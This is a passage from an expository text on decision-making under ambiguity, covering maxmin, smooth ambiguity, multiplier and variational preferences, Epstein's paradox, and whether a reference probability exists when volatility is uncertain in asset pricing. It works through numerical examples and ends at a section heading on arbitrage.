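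Caution is the only source of pessimism in this account, and Gilboa and colleagues call it a much more demanding assumption than Consistency. Without it, a maxmin agent may use any smaller closed and convex set of priors within the set used by the unanimity rule. She could then value the claim at 0.45 without contradicting any objective judgment. If her subjective ranking satisfies full independence, her set contains only one prior and she is a Bayesian. A Bayesian and a maxmin agent can therefore accept the same evidence and the same objective ranking, and differ only in how they complete that ranking.

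That account works best when people agree on which priors the evidence allows, and Gilboa and colleagues do not think such agreement is automatic. They compare deciding what counts as hard evidence to a statistician's choice of significance level, the threshold at which she rejects a hypothesis. With a stricter standard for ruling out priors, the manufacturer's range might widen from 0.3 to 0.6 to 0.2 to 0.7, and the lowest expected value of enlarging his works would fall from 90 to 80.

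## Weighting the priors or penalising distance from one of them

Under maxmin and the unanimity rule, a prior is either in the set or ignored, whereas other theories let some priors count more than others. The manufacturer may weight each prior by how likely he thinks it is to be right, or he may start from one favoured prior and give the others less influence the further they are from it.

### The smooth ambiguity model

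Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, weight the priors. In their model a person ranks an option f by

V(f) = sum over all priors p of μ(p) × φ(expected utility of f under p).

The utility function U describes her attitude to risk. The second-order prior μ gives the probability she assigns to p being the right prior. The shape of the increasing function φ describes her attitude to ambiguity. If φ is a straight line, only the average of the expected utilities matters, and she acts like a Bayesian whose prior is the μ-weighted average of the priors. If φ is concave, so that it flattens as it rises, she dislikes spread in expected utility across the priors, much as a risk-averse person dislikes spread in wealth.

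Suppose Ellsberg's bettor thinks the 60 unknown balls are either all black or all yellow, with equal probability. Bet II then gives an expected utility of 0 or 2/3, while bet I gives 1/3 in both cases. The averages are equal, so a concave φ makes her prefer bet I. Bet III gives 1/3 or 1, while bet IV gives 2/3 in both cases, so she prefers bet IV for the same reason.

Now let the manufacturer take two priors seriously, one with a probability of strong demand of 0.3 and one with 0.6, and think them equally likely to be right. Enlarging the works has an expected value of 90 under one and 120 under the other, and leaving them alone earns 100. Let φ(x) = −e^(−αx), where α measures his ambiguity aversion. Enlarging is then worth as much to him as a sure

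−(1/α) × ln[½ × e^(−90α) + ½ × e^(−120α)].

| α | Sure amount worth as much as enlarging |
|---|---|
| close to 0 | 105 |
| 0.01 | 103.9 |
| 0.05 | 99.8 |
| 0.1 | 96.4 |
| 1 | 90.7 |
| growing without limit | 90 |

The top row is the Bayesian average and the bottom row is the maxmin value for these two priors. He enlarges the works if α is below about 0.048.

The working-paper version, Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2002), *A Smooth Model of Decision Making Under Ambiguity*, shows how a person's choices reveal U, μ and φ. Her choices between lotteries with known odds reveal U. Her bets on which prior is right, for example on which of several experts is the best informed, reveal μ and a second utility function v. A further axiom connects the two kinds of choice by requiring her to value an ordinary option the same as a bet on the priors that pays, for each prior, the sure amount the option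 would be worth to her if she knew that prior was right. The function φ converts U into v. If φ is concave, she is more cautious about a 20 per cent chance that an expert is right, which is only her guess, than about a 20 per cent chance in a lottery.

Klibanoff and colleagues think the model's main advantage is that it separates ambiguity, which μ describes, from people's attitude to it, which φ describes. The set of priors in a maxmin model combines the two, but in the smooth model an economist can hold μ fixed and study what changes when people become more ambiguity averse.

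The smooth model also removes the no-trade range. Suppose an investor with certain wealth thinks a claim pays 1 with probability either 0.4 or 0.6, and gives the two priors equal weight. At a price of 0.45 a maxmin investor does not trade. With the exponential φ and utility equal to money, the smooth investor buys about 5.5/α claims, which shrinks as α grows but never reaches zero.

### Distorting a reference model

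From 2001 Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent adapted a method that engineers use to control systems they understand only roughly. Their decision maker has one reference model q and suspects that it is somewhat wrong. She imagines an adversary who replaces q with another distribution p in order to hurt her, but who must pay a penalty for moving away from q. She values an option by

V(f) = minimum over all p of [expected utility of f under p + λ × R(p, q)],

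R(p, q) = sum over all states s of p(s) × ln[p(s)/q(s)].

R is the relative entropy of p with respect to q. It is zero when p equals q and grows as the two become easier to distinguish using data, so economists often use statistical tests to help choose λ. A high λ means she largely trusts q. Economists call her preferences multiplier preferences.

To find the worst distortion for the manufacturer, let his reference probability of strong demand be 0.45, the average of his two priors. If the adversary changes it to p, the quantity to minimise is

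60 + 100p + λ × [p × ln(p/0.45) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/0.55)].

Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives

100 + λ × [ln(p/0.45) − ln((1 − p)/0.55)] = 0,

and therefore

p/(1 − p) = (0.45/0.55) × e^(−100/λ).

The adversary multiplies the odds of strong demand by e^(−100/λ), where 100 is the difference in utility between strong and weak demand. The same calculation with any number of states shows that the worst distribution is proportional to q(s) × e^(−U(f(s))/λ), so good states lose probability and bad ones gain it. Putting this back into the definition of V gives

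V(f) = −λ × ln[sum over all states s of q(s) × e^(−U(f(s))/λ)].

With λ at 500, the worst-case probability of strong demand is 0.40 and enlarging is worth 102.5. With λ at 100, the figures are 0.23 and 93.5, so he does not enlarge. As λ approaches zero, the value of enlarging falls towards 60, well below the limit of 90 in the smooth model, because the adversary can choose any probability of strong demand, not just 0.3 or 0.6.

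Doubt of this kind also affects prices. The investor with logarithmic utility who consumes 100 today and 50 in a recession will pay 4 cents for a claim to $1 in a recession if she fully trusts a 2 per cent probability of one. If λ is 1, the utility loss of ln 2 doubles the odds of a recession in her worst case, so she will pay 7.8 cents, about as much as if she fully trusted a probability of 4 per cent.

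### Variational preferences

In 2006 Fabio Maccheroni, Massimo Marinacci and Aldo Rustichini placed multiplier preferences and maxmin in one family, which they called variational preferences:

V(f) = minimum over all p of [expected utility of f under p + c(p)].

The penalty c is convex, never negative, and zero for at least one distribution. Maxmin has a penalty of zero for every prior in the set and an infinite penalty outside it. Multiplier preferences have the penalty λ × R(p, q).

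The axioms differ from those of Gilboa and Schmeidler mainly in using a weaker form of certainty-independence. Adding the same amount of utility to every outcome of both options still cannot change their ranking, but multiplying all the stakes can. With λ at 500, the manufacturer prefers enlarging, worth 102.5, to a sure 100. If every payoff is multiplied by five, enlarging is worth 467, so he prefers the sure 500. Under maxmin, with utility equal to money, his decision would be the same at either scale.

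### When every listed model may be wrong

Multiplier preferences suit someone who has one model and doubts it. A maxmin decision maker has several models and, on the usual reading, takes for granted that one of them is right. Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, combine the two doubts. Their decision maker lists a set Q of structured models, which have some scientific motivation, such as the climate models available to a government. She fears that all of them are wrong, so she also considers every other distribution, but only as protection against errors in the listed models. She values an option by

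V(f) = minimum over all p of [expected utility of f under p + lowest value of c(p, q) over all q in Q],

where c(p, q) measures the distance of p from q. If c is λ times relative entropy, she can calculate the multiplier value for each listed model and take the lowest. For the manufacturer with λ at 500, enlarging is worth 88.0 when the listed model has a probability of 0.3 and 117.6 when it has 0.6. He therefore values it at 88.0, which is 2 less than under maxmin.

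Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues use the two rankings of Gilboa and colleagues. One option dominates another if its penalised value is at least as high for every model in a set Q, and Caution settles the remaining comparisons. Q is given as part of the decision problem, whereas Gilboa and Schmeidler infer their set from choices. If the dominance ranking satisfied certainty-independence, the decision maker would use maxmin over Q, as if she had no fear that all her models were wrong. The weaker axiom of variational preferences is therefore necessary for that fear to affect her choices.

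The same paper covers penalties other than relative entropy. One of them, the Gini index, gives

V(f) = lowest value over all q in Q of [mean utility under q − variance of utility under q/(2λ)],

as long as the variance term is not so large that she would turn down an improvement. Investors who trade off mean against variance, as many do, are thus also guarding against errors in their model.

Without Caution, the decision maker can put a second-order prior on the listed models and apply a concave φ to their penalised values. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues interpret this prior as the probability that a model is the closest approximation to the truth, because it cannot be the probability that a model is right if all of them may be wrong.

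The manufacturer now has two penalties, λ for doubts about each model and ξ for doubts about the weights on the models, where ξ is 1/α in the exponential φ. Hashidate (2026), in *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility*, asks when they reduce to one. If λ and ξ are equal, the logarithm in the multiplier formula cancels the exponential in φ, so the weights on the two priors matter only through the average prior they produce. With both penalties at 100, she values enlarging at 93.5, exactly the multiplier value for the single reference probability of 0.45.

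If the penalties differ, one reference model with one penalty generally cannot reproduce her choices. Hashidate's example has two equally weighted forecasts for next year's economy:

| Forecast | Boom | Normal | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Pessimistic | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

With λ at 1 and ξ at 3, the equivalent single penalty is 1 for a claim on a normal year and 1.06 for a claim on a boom. Doubts about the weights do not affect the normal-year claim, because the forecasts agree about normal years. Their disagreement about booms accounts for about 10 per cent of the variance of the boom claim. An economist who observes choices over both kinds of claim could in principle estimate λ and ξ separately.

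Formenti uses these preferences in games that people play repeatedly with changing opponents. Even if a player's forecast of the others' behaviour is correct, her fear that it is slightly wrong can upset a Nash equilibrium in which players randomise. This does not happen in earlier theories with ambiguity-averse players.

### Epstein's paradox

The smooth model relies on bets about which prior is right, and Epstein (2010), in *A Paradox for the "Smooth Ambiguity" Model of Preference*, attacked it there. In his thought experiment, one urn holds balls labelled r, b or g. A third of them are r, and nobody knows how the rest divide between b and g. The label of a ball drawn from this urn decides how to fill a second urn with three coloured balls:

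- after r, one red, one blue and one green;
- after b, one red and two blue;
- after g, one red and two green.

People can bet on the label or on the colour of a ball from the second urn. Someone who would rather bet on red than on blue should also, it seems, prefer betting on the label r to betting on b. She has even more reason to with the labels, because blue has a chance of at least 1/9 while b may have none. But if the states are the three colours, the label determines which prior is right, and the smooth model treats people as ordinary Bayesians when they bet on which prior is right. In the model, they therefore cannot make Ellsberg's choices when betting on labels.

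Epstein considered a variant in which people learn that the label urn contains at least some b and some g balls. A bet on blue should now look less ambiguous and so be worth more. But by symmetry μ gives each label a probability of 1/3 before and after the news, so only a change in φ could explain the higher value. In that case a person's φ changes from one situation to the next, and Epstein concluded that economists should not measure it in urn experiments and then use it to explain share prices, as several had done.

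In their reply, Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2012), in *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, argue that Epstein left out some of the states. What people know and learn concerns the make-up of the label urn, so each state has to record both the label and the colour, and each prior has to correspond to a possible make-up. If the label urn holds six balls, two of them r, there are five:

| Make-up of the label urn | Chance of b | Chance of blue |
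|---|---|---|
| 4 b, 0 g | 2/3 | 5/9 |
| 3 b, 1 g | 1/2 | 4/9 |
| 2 b, 2 g | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 b, 3 g | 1/6 | 2/9 |
| 0 b, 4 g | 0 | 1/9 |

Suppose that the five make-ups have equal weight and that φ is the square root. A bet on r or on red has a known chance of 1/3. A bet on blue is worth the same as a bet with a known chance of 0.31, and a bet on b the same as a bet with a known chance of 0.25. The bettor therefore makes Ellsberg's choices in both urns and is more averse to betting on labels. If she learns that there is at least one b and at least one g, the top and bottom rows drop out. The value of the bet on blue then rises to 0.33 and that of the bet on b to 0.32, although φ is unchanged.

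This answers the example as Epstein constructed it, but the same difficulty can recur because the bettor is now a Bayesian about which of the five make-ups is right. If a third urn determined the make-up, one could repeat the paradox with bets on that urn, and the answer would again be to add states. Epstein had foreseen this reply and objected that, when the label urn exists only in someone's mind, adding states makes it impossible to refute the model's assumption about bets on priors. Klibanoff and colleagues respond that one can still test the assumption with real urns, and that their rule for choosing states, to include whatever the person has information about, does not depend on the results.

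Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, derive the smooth formula from choices between ordinary options, without separate bets on the priors. Their derivation covers the special case of someone who believes that data could reveal the right prior.

Epstein's second thought experiment has two urns, each with 50 red or blue balls in unknown proportion, filled independently by two strangers. A person can bet on red from one urn or let a fair coin choose the urn. Under maxmin the coin has no value, because the worst case is that neither urn contains a red ball. The coin does have value in the smooth model. Suppose each urn is equally likely to be all red or all blue. A bet on one urn then has an expected utility of 0 or 1, while the bet with the coin has an expected utility of one half whenever the urns differ, which happens with probability one half. With the square root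 for φ, the bet on one urn is worth as much as a known 0.25 chance of winning, and the bet with the coin is worth as much as a known 0.36 chance.

Epstein thought it natural to be indifferent to the coin. Klibanoff and colleagues compare the coin to spreading money over independent risks. Their argument seems better, since both urns would have no red balls only after two separate pieces of bad luck. They also cite an experiment by Robin Cubitt, Gijs van de Kuilen and Sujoy Mukerji that found a link between ambiguity aversion and a preference for such mixtures.

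### How much still depends on one prior

Multiplier preferences with a single reference model are the closest to Savage's expected utility, because V ranks options exactly as expected utility does under the prior q with the utility function −e^(−U/λ). If the reference model gives each colour in Ellsberg's urn a probability of one third, the bettor is indifferent between bets I and II and between bets III and IV. Her doubts make her behave as if she were more risk averse, and they can be told apart from risk aversion only when she compares these bets with lotteries whose odds she trusts. A penalty of this kind can produce Ellsberg's choices only if Q contains more than one model.

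The decision can also still depend on the choice of reference model. With λ at 200, the manufacturer enlarges the works if his reference probability is above 0.46, whereas without any penalty the threshold is 0.4. He could defend a reference probability of either 0.45 or 0.5, but the two lead to opposite decisions. When losses have no limit, this dependence can be worse than under expected utility. The penalised value contains the average of e^(loss/λ), which is infinite for any λ if the probability of large losses falls off only as a power of their size, even though expected utility may be finite under the same distribution.

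In the smooth model, the second-order prior loses influence only as the person comes closer to judging by the worst case alone. If the manufacturer lowers the weight on his pessimistic prior from 50 to 10 per cent, the value of enlarging rises from 105 to 117 if he is Bayesian, but only from 90.7 to 92.3 if α is 1. He is then close to maxmin, where the value depends on which priors are on the list and not on their weights. Epstein adds that maxmin requires only a list of priors, while the smooth model also requires the weights and φ.

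Both approaches use a single distribution to determine which events are impossible. Relative entropy is infinite if p gives positive probability to an event that is null under q, so the adversary can make a fire more likely but cannot introduce one that has probability zero under q. In the smooth model, as Klibanoff and colleagues show, an event is null if μ gives probability zero to the set of priors under which the event has positive probability. Suppose an investor spreads μ evenly over volatilities from 10 to 30 per cent. The event that volatility is exactly 20 per cent is certain under one of her priors, but μ gives that prior a probability of zero, so the event is null for her. It is not null for a maxmin investor with the same priors.

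## Can the impossible events be fixed in advance?

An event can be null for an investor who uses the smooth model but not for one who uses maxmin with the same priors. A modeler who uses a set of priors therefore has to decide which events count as impossible, and can make this easier by restricting the set.

Some models require all the priors in the set to be equivalent. Others require only that the set be dominated by a reference probability, which is weaker because any prior in an equivalent set can serve as that reference.

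Paul Halmos and Leonard Savage proved in 1949 that for any dominated set of priors, one can average a list of priors from the set to get a reference probability whose null events are exactly the polar events. So a single distribution can fix what is impossible for a person only if her set is dominated, and in that case it can be built from her own priors. According to *Projective functions* (2025), the earliest literature on sets of priors assumed domination.

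### Uncertainty about growth

*Ambiguity, Risk, and Asset Returns in Continuous Time* (Chen and Epstein, 2002) develops a maxmin model for investors who trade continuously, with all the priors equivalent. The investor is unsure only about drift, the average rate at which a price or another random quantity grows.

*Ambiguous Volatility and Asset Pricing in Continuous Time* (Epstein and Ji, 2012) illustrates this with a sequence of urns. Time runs in short periods of length h. In each period someone draws a ball from a new urn holding 100 red and green balls. Red moves a variable B up by √h, and green moves it down by √h. If every urn is half red, then as h shrinks B becomes a Brownian motion, the continuous random movement behind the Black–Scholes model. If instead the share of red balls is only known to lie close to one half, it can be written as ½ + ½ × θ × √h, with θ somewhere between −κ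 and κ. The average move per period is then θ × h, so θ is the drift. The variance is h − (θh)², almost exactly h whatever θ is.

To compare a prior with drift θ to the driftless one, take any path and ask how much more likely it is under the first. Each upward move multiplies its probability by 1 + θ√h and each downward move by 1 − θ√h. For small h the logarithms of these factors are close to θ√h − θ²h/2 and −θ√h − θ²h/2. Adding them up over a total time T gives the ratio of the two probabilities:

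e^(θ × B − θ² × T/2),

where B is now the total movement over the period. Girsanov's theorem extends this formula to continuous time and to drifts that vary with time and with the path so far.

The ratio is positive and finite for every path, so an event with probability zero under one drift also has probability zero under the other. For a share with a volatility of 20 per cent, comparing expected growth of 5 per cent with none gives a θ of 0.05/0.2, or 0.25. Over one year, the higher growth rate makes a path that ends one standard deviation up 1.24 times as likely and one that ends one standard deviation down 0.75 times as likely, so both remain possible.

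Chen and Epstein work in the other direction, starting from a reference probability P, choosing a range of drifts, and using the formula to turn each drift into a prior. P need not be the true distribution. It serves only to define the null events, so any equivalent distribution would do as well. The investor can be unsure enough about growth that part of the return on shares is a premium for ambiguity, yet have no doubt about which events are possible.

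Whether priors agree on which events are impossible depends on the horizon. Riedel (2007) points out in *Optimal Stopping under Ambiguity* that two priors with different means become mutually singular over an infinite horizon, because the long-run average reveals which one is right. He therefore assumes equivalence only for events settled by some finite date.

### Uncertainty about volatility

Now suppose that volatility is a constant s and that the price has no drift. Divide a period of length T into n equal steps. Each move in the logarithm of the price is s × √(T/n) × Z, where Z is a standard normal variable, independent from step to step. The sum of the squared moves is

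s² × T × (average of n values of Z²).

The average has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2/n, so the sum settles down to s² × T as the steps get shorter. For one year and two different volatilities:

| Steps in the year | Sum at 20 per cent | Sum at 30 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.04, give or take 0.0036 | 0.09, give or take 0.0080 |
| 100,000 | 0.04, give or take 0.0002 | 0.09, give or take 0.0004 |
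| without limit | exactly 0.04 | exactly 0.09 |

The last row holds with probability one. As we repeatedly halve the steps, n is 2, 4, 8 and so on. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that the sum misses s²T by more than a given amount ε is at most 2s⁴T²/(n × ε²). These bounds add up to a finite total, so with probability one only finitely many of the sums miss by more than ε. This is true for every ε, so the sums converge to s²T.

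The event "the accumulated squared movement over the year equals 0.04" therefore has probability one at a volatility of 20 per cent and probability zero at 30, which makes the two priors mutually singular. *Ambiguous Volatility, Possibility and Utility in Continuous Time* (Epstein and Ji, 2013) uses this calculation to show why models of uncertain volatility cannot start from a single probability the way models of uncertain drift do.

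The urns show what goes wrong with the reweighting. Add yellow balls, which leave B where it is, and keep the red and green balls equal in number. More yellow balls mean lower volatility. Compare a prior with 10 yellow balls in every urn to one with 20. If the first is right, each draw adds on average

0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.8) = 0.037

to the logarithm of the probability ratio. After 250 draws the typical ratio is almost 10,000 to 1, and with more frequent draws it grows without limit. With two drifts each draw adds about θ²h/2, so shorter periods bring more draws but proportionally less information from each. The total over a year stays at θ²/2, or 0.03 in the example with growth of 5 per cent.

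With only two possible volatilities, the average of the two priors still dominates both. With an interval of volatilities, no reference probability dominates all the priors, for the same reason as in the set with one prior for each share price between 50 and 150. Each volatility has its own event of probability one, no two of these events overlap, and an interval contains too many volatilities to list. Any reference probability therefore gives probability zero to some event that has probability one under one of the priors. This is true even of a narrow interval, such as 19.9 to 20.1 per cent.

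Epstein and Ji give a reason for an investor to consider a whole interval of volatilities. They imagine that expert econometricians provide two models of randomly changing volatility, perhaps one by John Hull and Alan White and one by Heston. Both fit the data about equally well, but they give different option prices. Putting a probability of one half on each would leave out the models between them, such as their average, which may do just as well if both are only approximations. Epstein and Ji therefore admit every volatility process that stays between the lower and the higher of the two forecasts at each moment. The resulting set of priors is uncountable, and many of them are mutually singular.

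### Continuity axioms

An axiom about choice implies domination, so the case for it does not rest only on convenience. Kenneth Arrow introduced the axiom, monotone continuity, in 1970 for the theory with a single prior, and *Disappointment concordance and duet expectiles* (2024) restates it. Suppose a person prefers option f to option g. Take any outcome m, however bad, and a sequence of events, each contained in the one before, such that no state belongs to all of them. The axiom requires that, far enough along the sequence, she still prefers f to g after f's outcomes on the event are replaced by m.

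Chateauneuf, Maccheroni and colleagues (2005), in *Monotone continuous multiple priors*, showed that under maxmin the monotone continuity axiom holds exactly when the set of priors is weakly compact and every prior is countably additive, meaning that probabilities add up over infinite lists of mutually exclusive events. Amarante (2003), in *Ambiguity, Measurability and Multiple Priors*, studies a closely related model with an added assumption that rules out indivisible events. In that model, one measure dominates all the priors, so any event to which it assigns probability zero has probability zero under every prior.

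Domination already follows from the continuity axiom. For a maxmin agent, the axiom implies that along any such shrinking sequence of events, the highest probability that any prior in the set assigns must fall to zero. The rest of the argument has four steps.

1. Fix a small number ε. The aim is to find a finite list of priors from the set and a threshold δ such that any event with probability below δ under every listed prior has probability below ε under all the others too.
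2. Suppose no such list exists. Start with any prior P₁. There is then an event A₁ with probability below 1/2 under P₁ but at least ε under some other prior P₂. Likewise there is an event A₂ with probability below 1/4 under both P₁ and P₂ but at least ε under some P₃, and so on.
3. Let Bₙ be the event that at least one of Aₙ, Aₙ₊₁ and all later ones occurs. Under each prior in the sequence, the probability of Bₙ falls to zero as n grows. Now remove from every Bₙ the states that belong to all of them, which have probability zero under each of these priors. The remaining events shrink to nothing, but Pₙ₊₁ still gives the nth of them a probability of at least ε. This contradicts the axiom, so the list in step 1 exists.
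4. Make such a list for ε equal to 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, join the lists into one, and average all the priors on it with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. An event that is null under this average is null under every listed prior. It therefore has probability below every ε under any prior in the set, which means zero. The average is a reference probability.

The investor with an interval of volatilities violates the axiom. For each n, consider the band of volatilities strictly between 20 per cent and 20 per cent plus 1/n of a point. The bands shrink as n grows, and no volatility lies in all of them, but for each band some prior assigns probability one to a volatility inside it. Suppose a bet pays her a dollar unless realised volatility falls in the band. Under maxmin with utility equal to money, she values the bet at zero however narrow the band is, and she prefers a sure 50 cents.

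Her choice looks unreasonable, which counts in favour of the axiom. But the axiom has odd consequences too. Anyone who prefers a cent to nothing must also accept a cent together with a small enough chance of death. The axiom also cannot be tested, because it only requires that her preference hold somewhere along an infinite sequence, and someone who has turned down the first thousand bets may still accept the next.

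The axiom does not guarantee that the priors are equivalent, meaning that they agree on which events are null. Epstein and Marinacci (2007), in *Mutual Absolute Continuity of Multiple Priors*, proposed a separate condition on choices to ensure this, which Riedel cites as the behavioural foundation for assuming equivalence. Bets that pay 1 illustrate the condition. Under maxmin, a bet on an event is worth the event's lowest probability, and a bet against it is worth 1 minus its highest probability. If the priors are equivalent and one of them attains the lowest probability, a bet on an event is worth nothing only if the bet against it is worth 1.

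Ellsberg's bettor fails this test if she considers every mixture of black and yellow balls possible. A bet on black is then worth 0 to her, but a bet against black is worth 1/3, not 1. If she learns that the urn holds at least one black and one yellow ball, her priors become equivalent, and a bet on black is worth 1/90.

Riedel calls the case that equivalence excludes "degenerate", and interprets a shared list of null events as perfect knowledge of which events are sure. That interpretation does not fit Ellsberg's urn, because nothing the bettor has been told rules out an urn without black balls. But mixing every prior with a tenth of a per cent of the prior that gives each colour a third makes them all equivalent, and changes no bet's value by more than a tenth of a per cent of the prize. This does not work with an interval of volatilities, because no single distribution gives positive probability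 to every event that has positive probability under some prior.

A theorem in Alon and Lehrer's *Subjective multi-prior probability* (2012) suggests that agreement on null events can also come from a theory's technical assumptions. They study someone who counts one event as at least as likely as another only if every prior in a set agrees. Any set of priors is allowed when there are finitely many states. For infinitely many states, they add an assumption that the state space is rich, much like Savage's sixth axiom, and the priors must then agree on which events are null. The priors can still disagree about the probability of every event that is neither null nor certain.

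### Betting against an event that one prior rules out

Savage calls an event null if the decision maker is indifferent between any two options that differ only on that event, a definition restated in *A Savage-Like Axiomatization for Nonstandard Expected Utility* (2017). This definition supports using polar events rather than the null events of any one prior. If at least one of a maxmin decision maker's priors gives an event a probability q above zero, then replacing a sure payoff of 1 with 0 on that event lowers its value to at most 1 − q. She is not indifferent to the change, so the event is not null for her.

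Epstein and Ji make the same point about planning. Suppose that event A has probability zero under P and 1 per cent under another prior Q in the set. Someone offers the investor a bet that pays her 1 if A does not happen and costs her L if it does. Under P, she is certain to gain 1. Under Q, the bet is worth 0.99 − 0.01 × L, which is negative once L exceeds 99. An investor who judges by the worst case therefore turns the bet down when L is 100. She is not treating A as impossible, so her consumption plans must cover what she will do if A happens. How she should then revise P, which gave A zero probability, is a question about learning.

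The argument is convincing against a modeller who would take P's null events as the investor's own. It does not show that a reference probability is missing, because the average of P and Q dominates both. It also does not show that the investor should have included P. If P had given A a probability of one in a million, she would have turned down the same bet. She would also pay one millionth, instead of nothing, for a claim worth 1 if A happens, but no experiment could tell these two investors apart. Epstein and Ji need uncertainty about volatility, which gives an uncountable family of singular priors, to get from this argument to a set of priors without a reference probability.

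### Could data settle the matter?

If two models are mutually singular, some observation will show which one is wrong. Anyone who records a share price often enough can measure its realised volatility over a short period as precisely as she likes. One could argue that a sophisticated investor can then work out how volatility behaves, so she has no ambiguity left about it, and any priors still in dispute after a lot of data will be equivalent.

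Epstein and Ji first answer that the measurement of volatility is uncertain. They quote Peter Carr and Roger Lee, who reviewed the market for volatility derivatives and doubted that anyone could select the right model of volatility, since it is not directly observable and the prices used to infer it are noisy. Epstein and Ji's main answer is that even precise measurement is not enough, because the investor can infer next month's volatility from last month's only if the past is closely tied to the future.

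Suppose each urn has equal numbers of red and green balls and at most 20 yellow ones, and different people filled the urns independently. The variance of B per unit of time then lies between 0.8 and 1. After a thousand draws, the investor knows roughly how many yellow balls the used urns held on average, but she has learned nothing about the next urn. Chen and Epstein make the same distinction for drift. Repeated draws from one urn reveal its contents, whereas draws from a sequence of different urns need not remove the ambiguity. *Bayesian learning with multiple priors and non-vanishing ambiguity* starts from models of learning in which ambiguity fades and the decision maker finds the truth, and those models concern a single urn.

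Epstein and Ji concede that fully independent urns are an extreme case. In markets, volatility tends to persist, so a month of calm is good evidence about the next week and weaker evidence about the next year. Their general model allows for this by letting the interval of possible volatilities depend on everything that has happened so far. They compare their outlook with that of Andrew Lo and Mark Mueller, who describe markets whose parameters change too often for anyone to estimate accurately.

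The reply holds, and the timing of trades adds to the support it gets from the urns. A trader who sells a one-year call today must set the price before the year's volatility can be measured. She will learn whether it was 20 or 30 per cent only at the end of the year, which is too late to help her set the price. Data can narrow the interval she uses for the coming month, perhaps a great deal, but no interval has a reference probability, however narrow it is. Only a fully specified law for volatility, or a countable list of such laws, would supply one, and the detection argument gives no reason to believe that she has found either.

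The argument for detection has a further weakness in that complete separation needs a continuous price record. With 250 daily returns, any set of returns possible at a volatility of 20 per cent is also possible at 21, so the two priors are equivalent on daily data, and a year of such data leaves them hard to tell apart. If prices are recorded every second, the sum of squared moves begins to include jumps between buying and selling quotes, which are not part of the volatility she wants to know.

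### What a reference probability is good for

Epstein and Ji say that earlier work on utility was restricted to equivalent priors because of the technical demands of continuous-time modelling, not for economic reasons. Riedel's paper partly supports this. He interprets the assumption economically, but he also writes that weakening it would come at "a high technical cost".

A single reference probability lets a mathematician treat two payoffs as the same when they differ only on a null event, describe every prior by its density, and use the theorems of ordinary probability. Without one, each of these needs a replacement. For example, two payoffs count as the same if they are equal quasi-surely. *Non-Implementability of Arrow-Debreu Equilibria by Continuous Trading under Knightian Uncertainty* (2014) shows that continuity is also affected. Under one prior, any payoff with an expected value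 varies continuously with the path, apart from an event of arbitrarily small probability. With a nondominated set of priors, this continuity can fail, so the model has to impose it, which narrows the set of claims that people can trade.

The reduction can be drastic. With one prior for each share price between 50 and 150, every non-empty set of prices has probability one under some prior, so no non-empty set of exceptions counts as small. The condition then excludes a claim that pays 1 if the price ends above 100 and nothing otherwise, because its payoff jumps at 100, even though such claims trade in real markets.

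Models with many trading dates raise the problem of which sets have probabilities. The investor's possible beliefs at each date form a family that depends on the history. Some models assume that these families form analytic sets, a slightly wider class than the usual one, so that one can choose among the beliefs consistently. But the complement of an analytic set need not be analytic, which creates complications. *Projective functions* describes a more general setting that avoids this problem by using a wider class of sets. Part of the theory relies on projective determinacy, an axiom that does not follow from the standard axioms of set theory.

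An investor who wants to keep a reference probability can replace the interval of volatilities with a finite list. Volatilities of 10.00, 10.01, 10.02 and so on up to 30.00 per cent give 2,001 priors, and their average is a reference probability. The price of the one-year call differs by less than half a cent between neighbours on the list. For bounded payoffs that vary continuously with the path, a single countable subset of the priors gives exactly the same lowest and highest expected values as the full set, so a maxmin investor would value all such payoffs identically with or without a reference probability.

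The list makes a realised volatility of 20.005 per cent impossible, although the investor has no evidence against it and included its neighbours on both sides. If she wants a hedge that never fails, she would need to check it only at the listed volatilities, which would not guarantee that it works at the others. Domination is a harmless convenience for someone who only ranks continuous payoffs, but it is a real restriction for someone who wants statements that hold with certainty, as traders do when they look for arbitrage, and so it matters for pricing theory. Beißner (2012) notes in *Coherent Price Systems and Uncertainty-Neutral Valuation* that uncertainty about drift hardly changes how one values claims, while under singular priors a single pricing measure no longer suffices. Burzoni and colleagues replace the single measure with a set of measures that has the same polar events as the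 priors.

### Finite models

In a model with finitely many states, the dispute about domination cannot arise. Riedel observes that one can take the uniform distribution as the reference probability, since only the empty event has probability zero under it. Monotone continuity also holds, because a sequence of events that shrinks to the empty event must be empty from some point on.

Volatility is still uncertain, though, and this still affects prices. Suppose the urns with up to 20 yellow balls drive a share whose volatility is 20 per cent when they contain no yellow balls and 17.9 per cent at the lowest variance, 0.8. In the continuous limit, a one-year call at the current price is worth between 7.13 and 7.97, depending on how many yellow balls the urns contain. With one urn for each trading day, the range is almost the same, although the model then has a reference probability and the limit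 has none. Epstein and Ji cite a theorem that, as the periods shrink, the highest expected value of any suitably continuous payoff in the urn model approaches its highest expected value in the continuous model.

The distinction between equivalent and singular priors also becomes gradual. If the number of yellow balls lies between 1 and 20, all the priors over 250 draws are equivalent. But an investor should expect two or three yellow draws in the year if each urn has 1 yellow ball, and 50 if each has 20. If there are 20, the chance of ten or fewer yellow draws is below one in a billion. She can therefore tell these two priors apart in practice, even though no event has probability one under one prior and zero under the other.

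Even in finite models, priors can disagree about which events are impossible. If the urns may contain no yellow balls, one prior rules out a flat period, in which the share ends level with the bond, and the others allow it. In a market with one share and one bond, this determines whether a trader can replicate an option exactly. The call on the $50 share has a single price of $20 if a flat period is impossible, but it can have any price between $10 and $20 if a flat period is possible, however unlikely.

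## Arbitrage and price bounds without a reference probability

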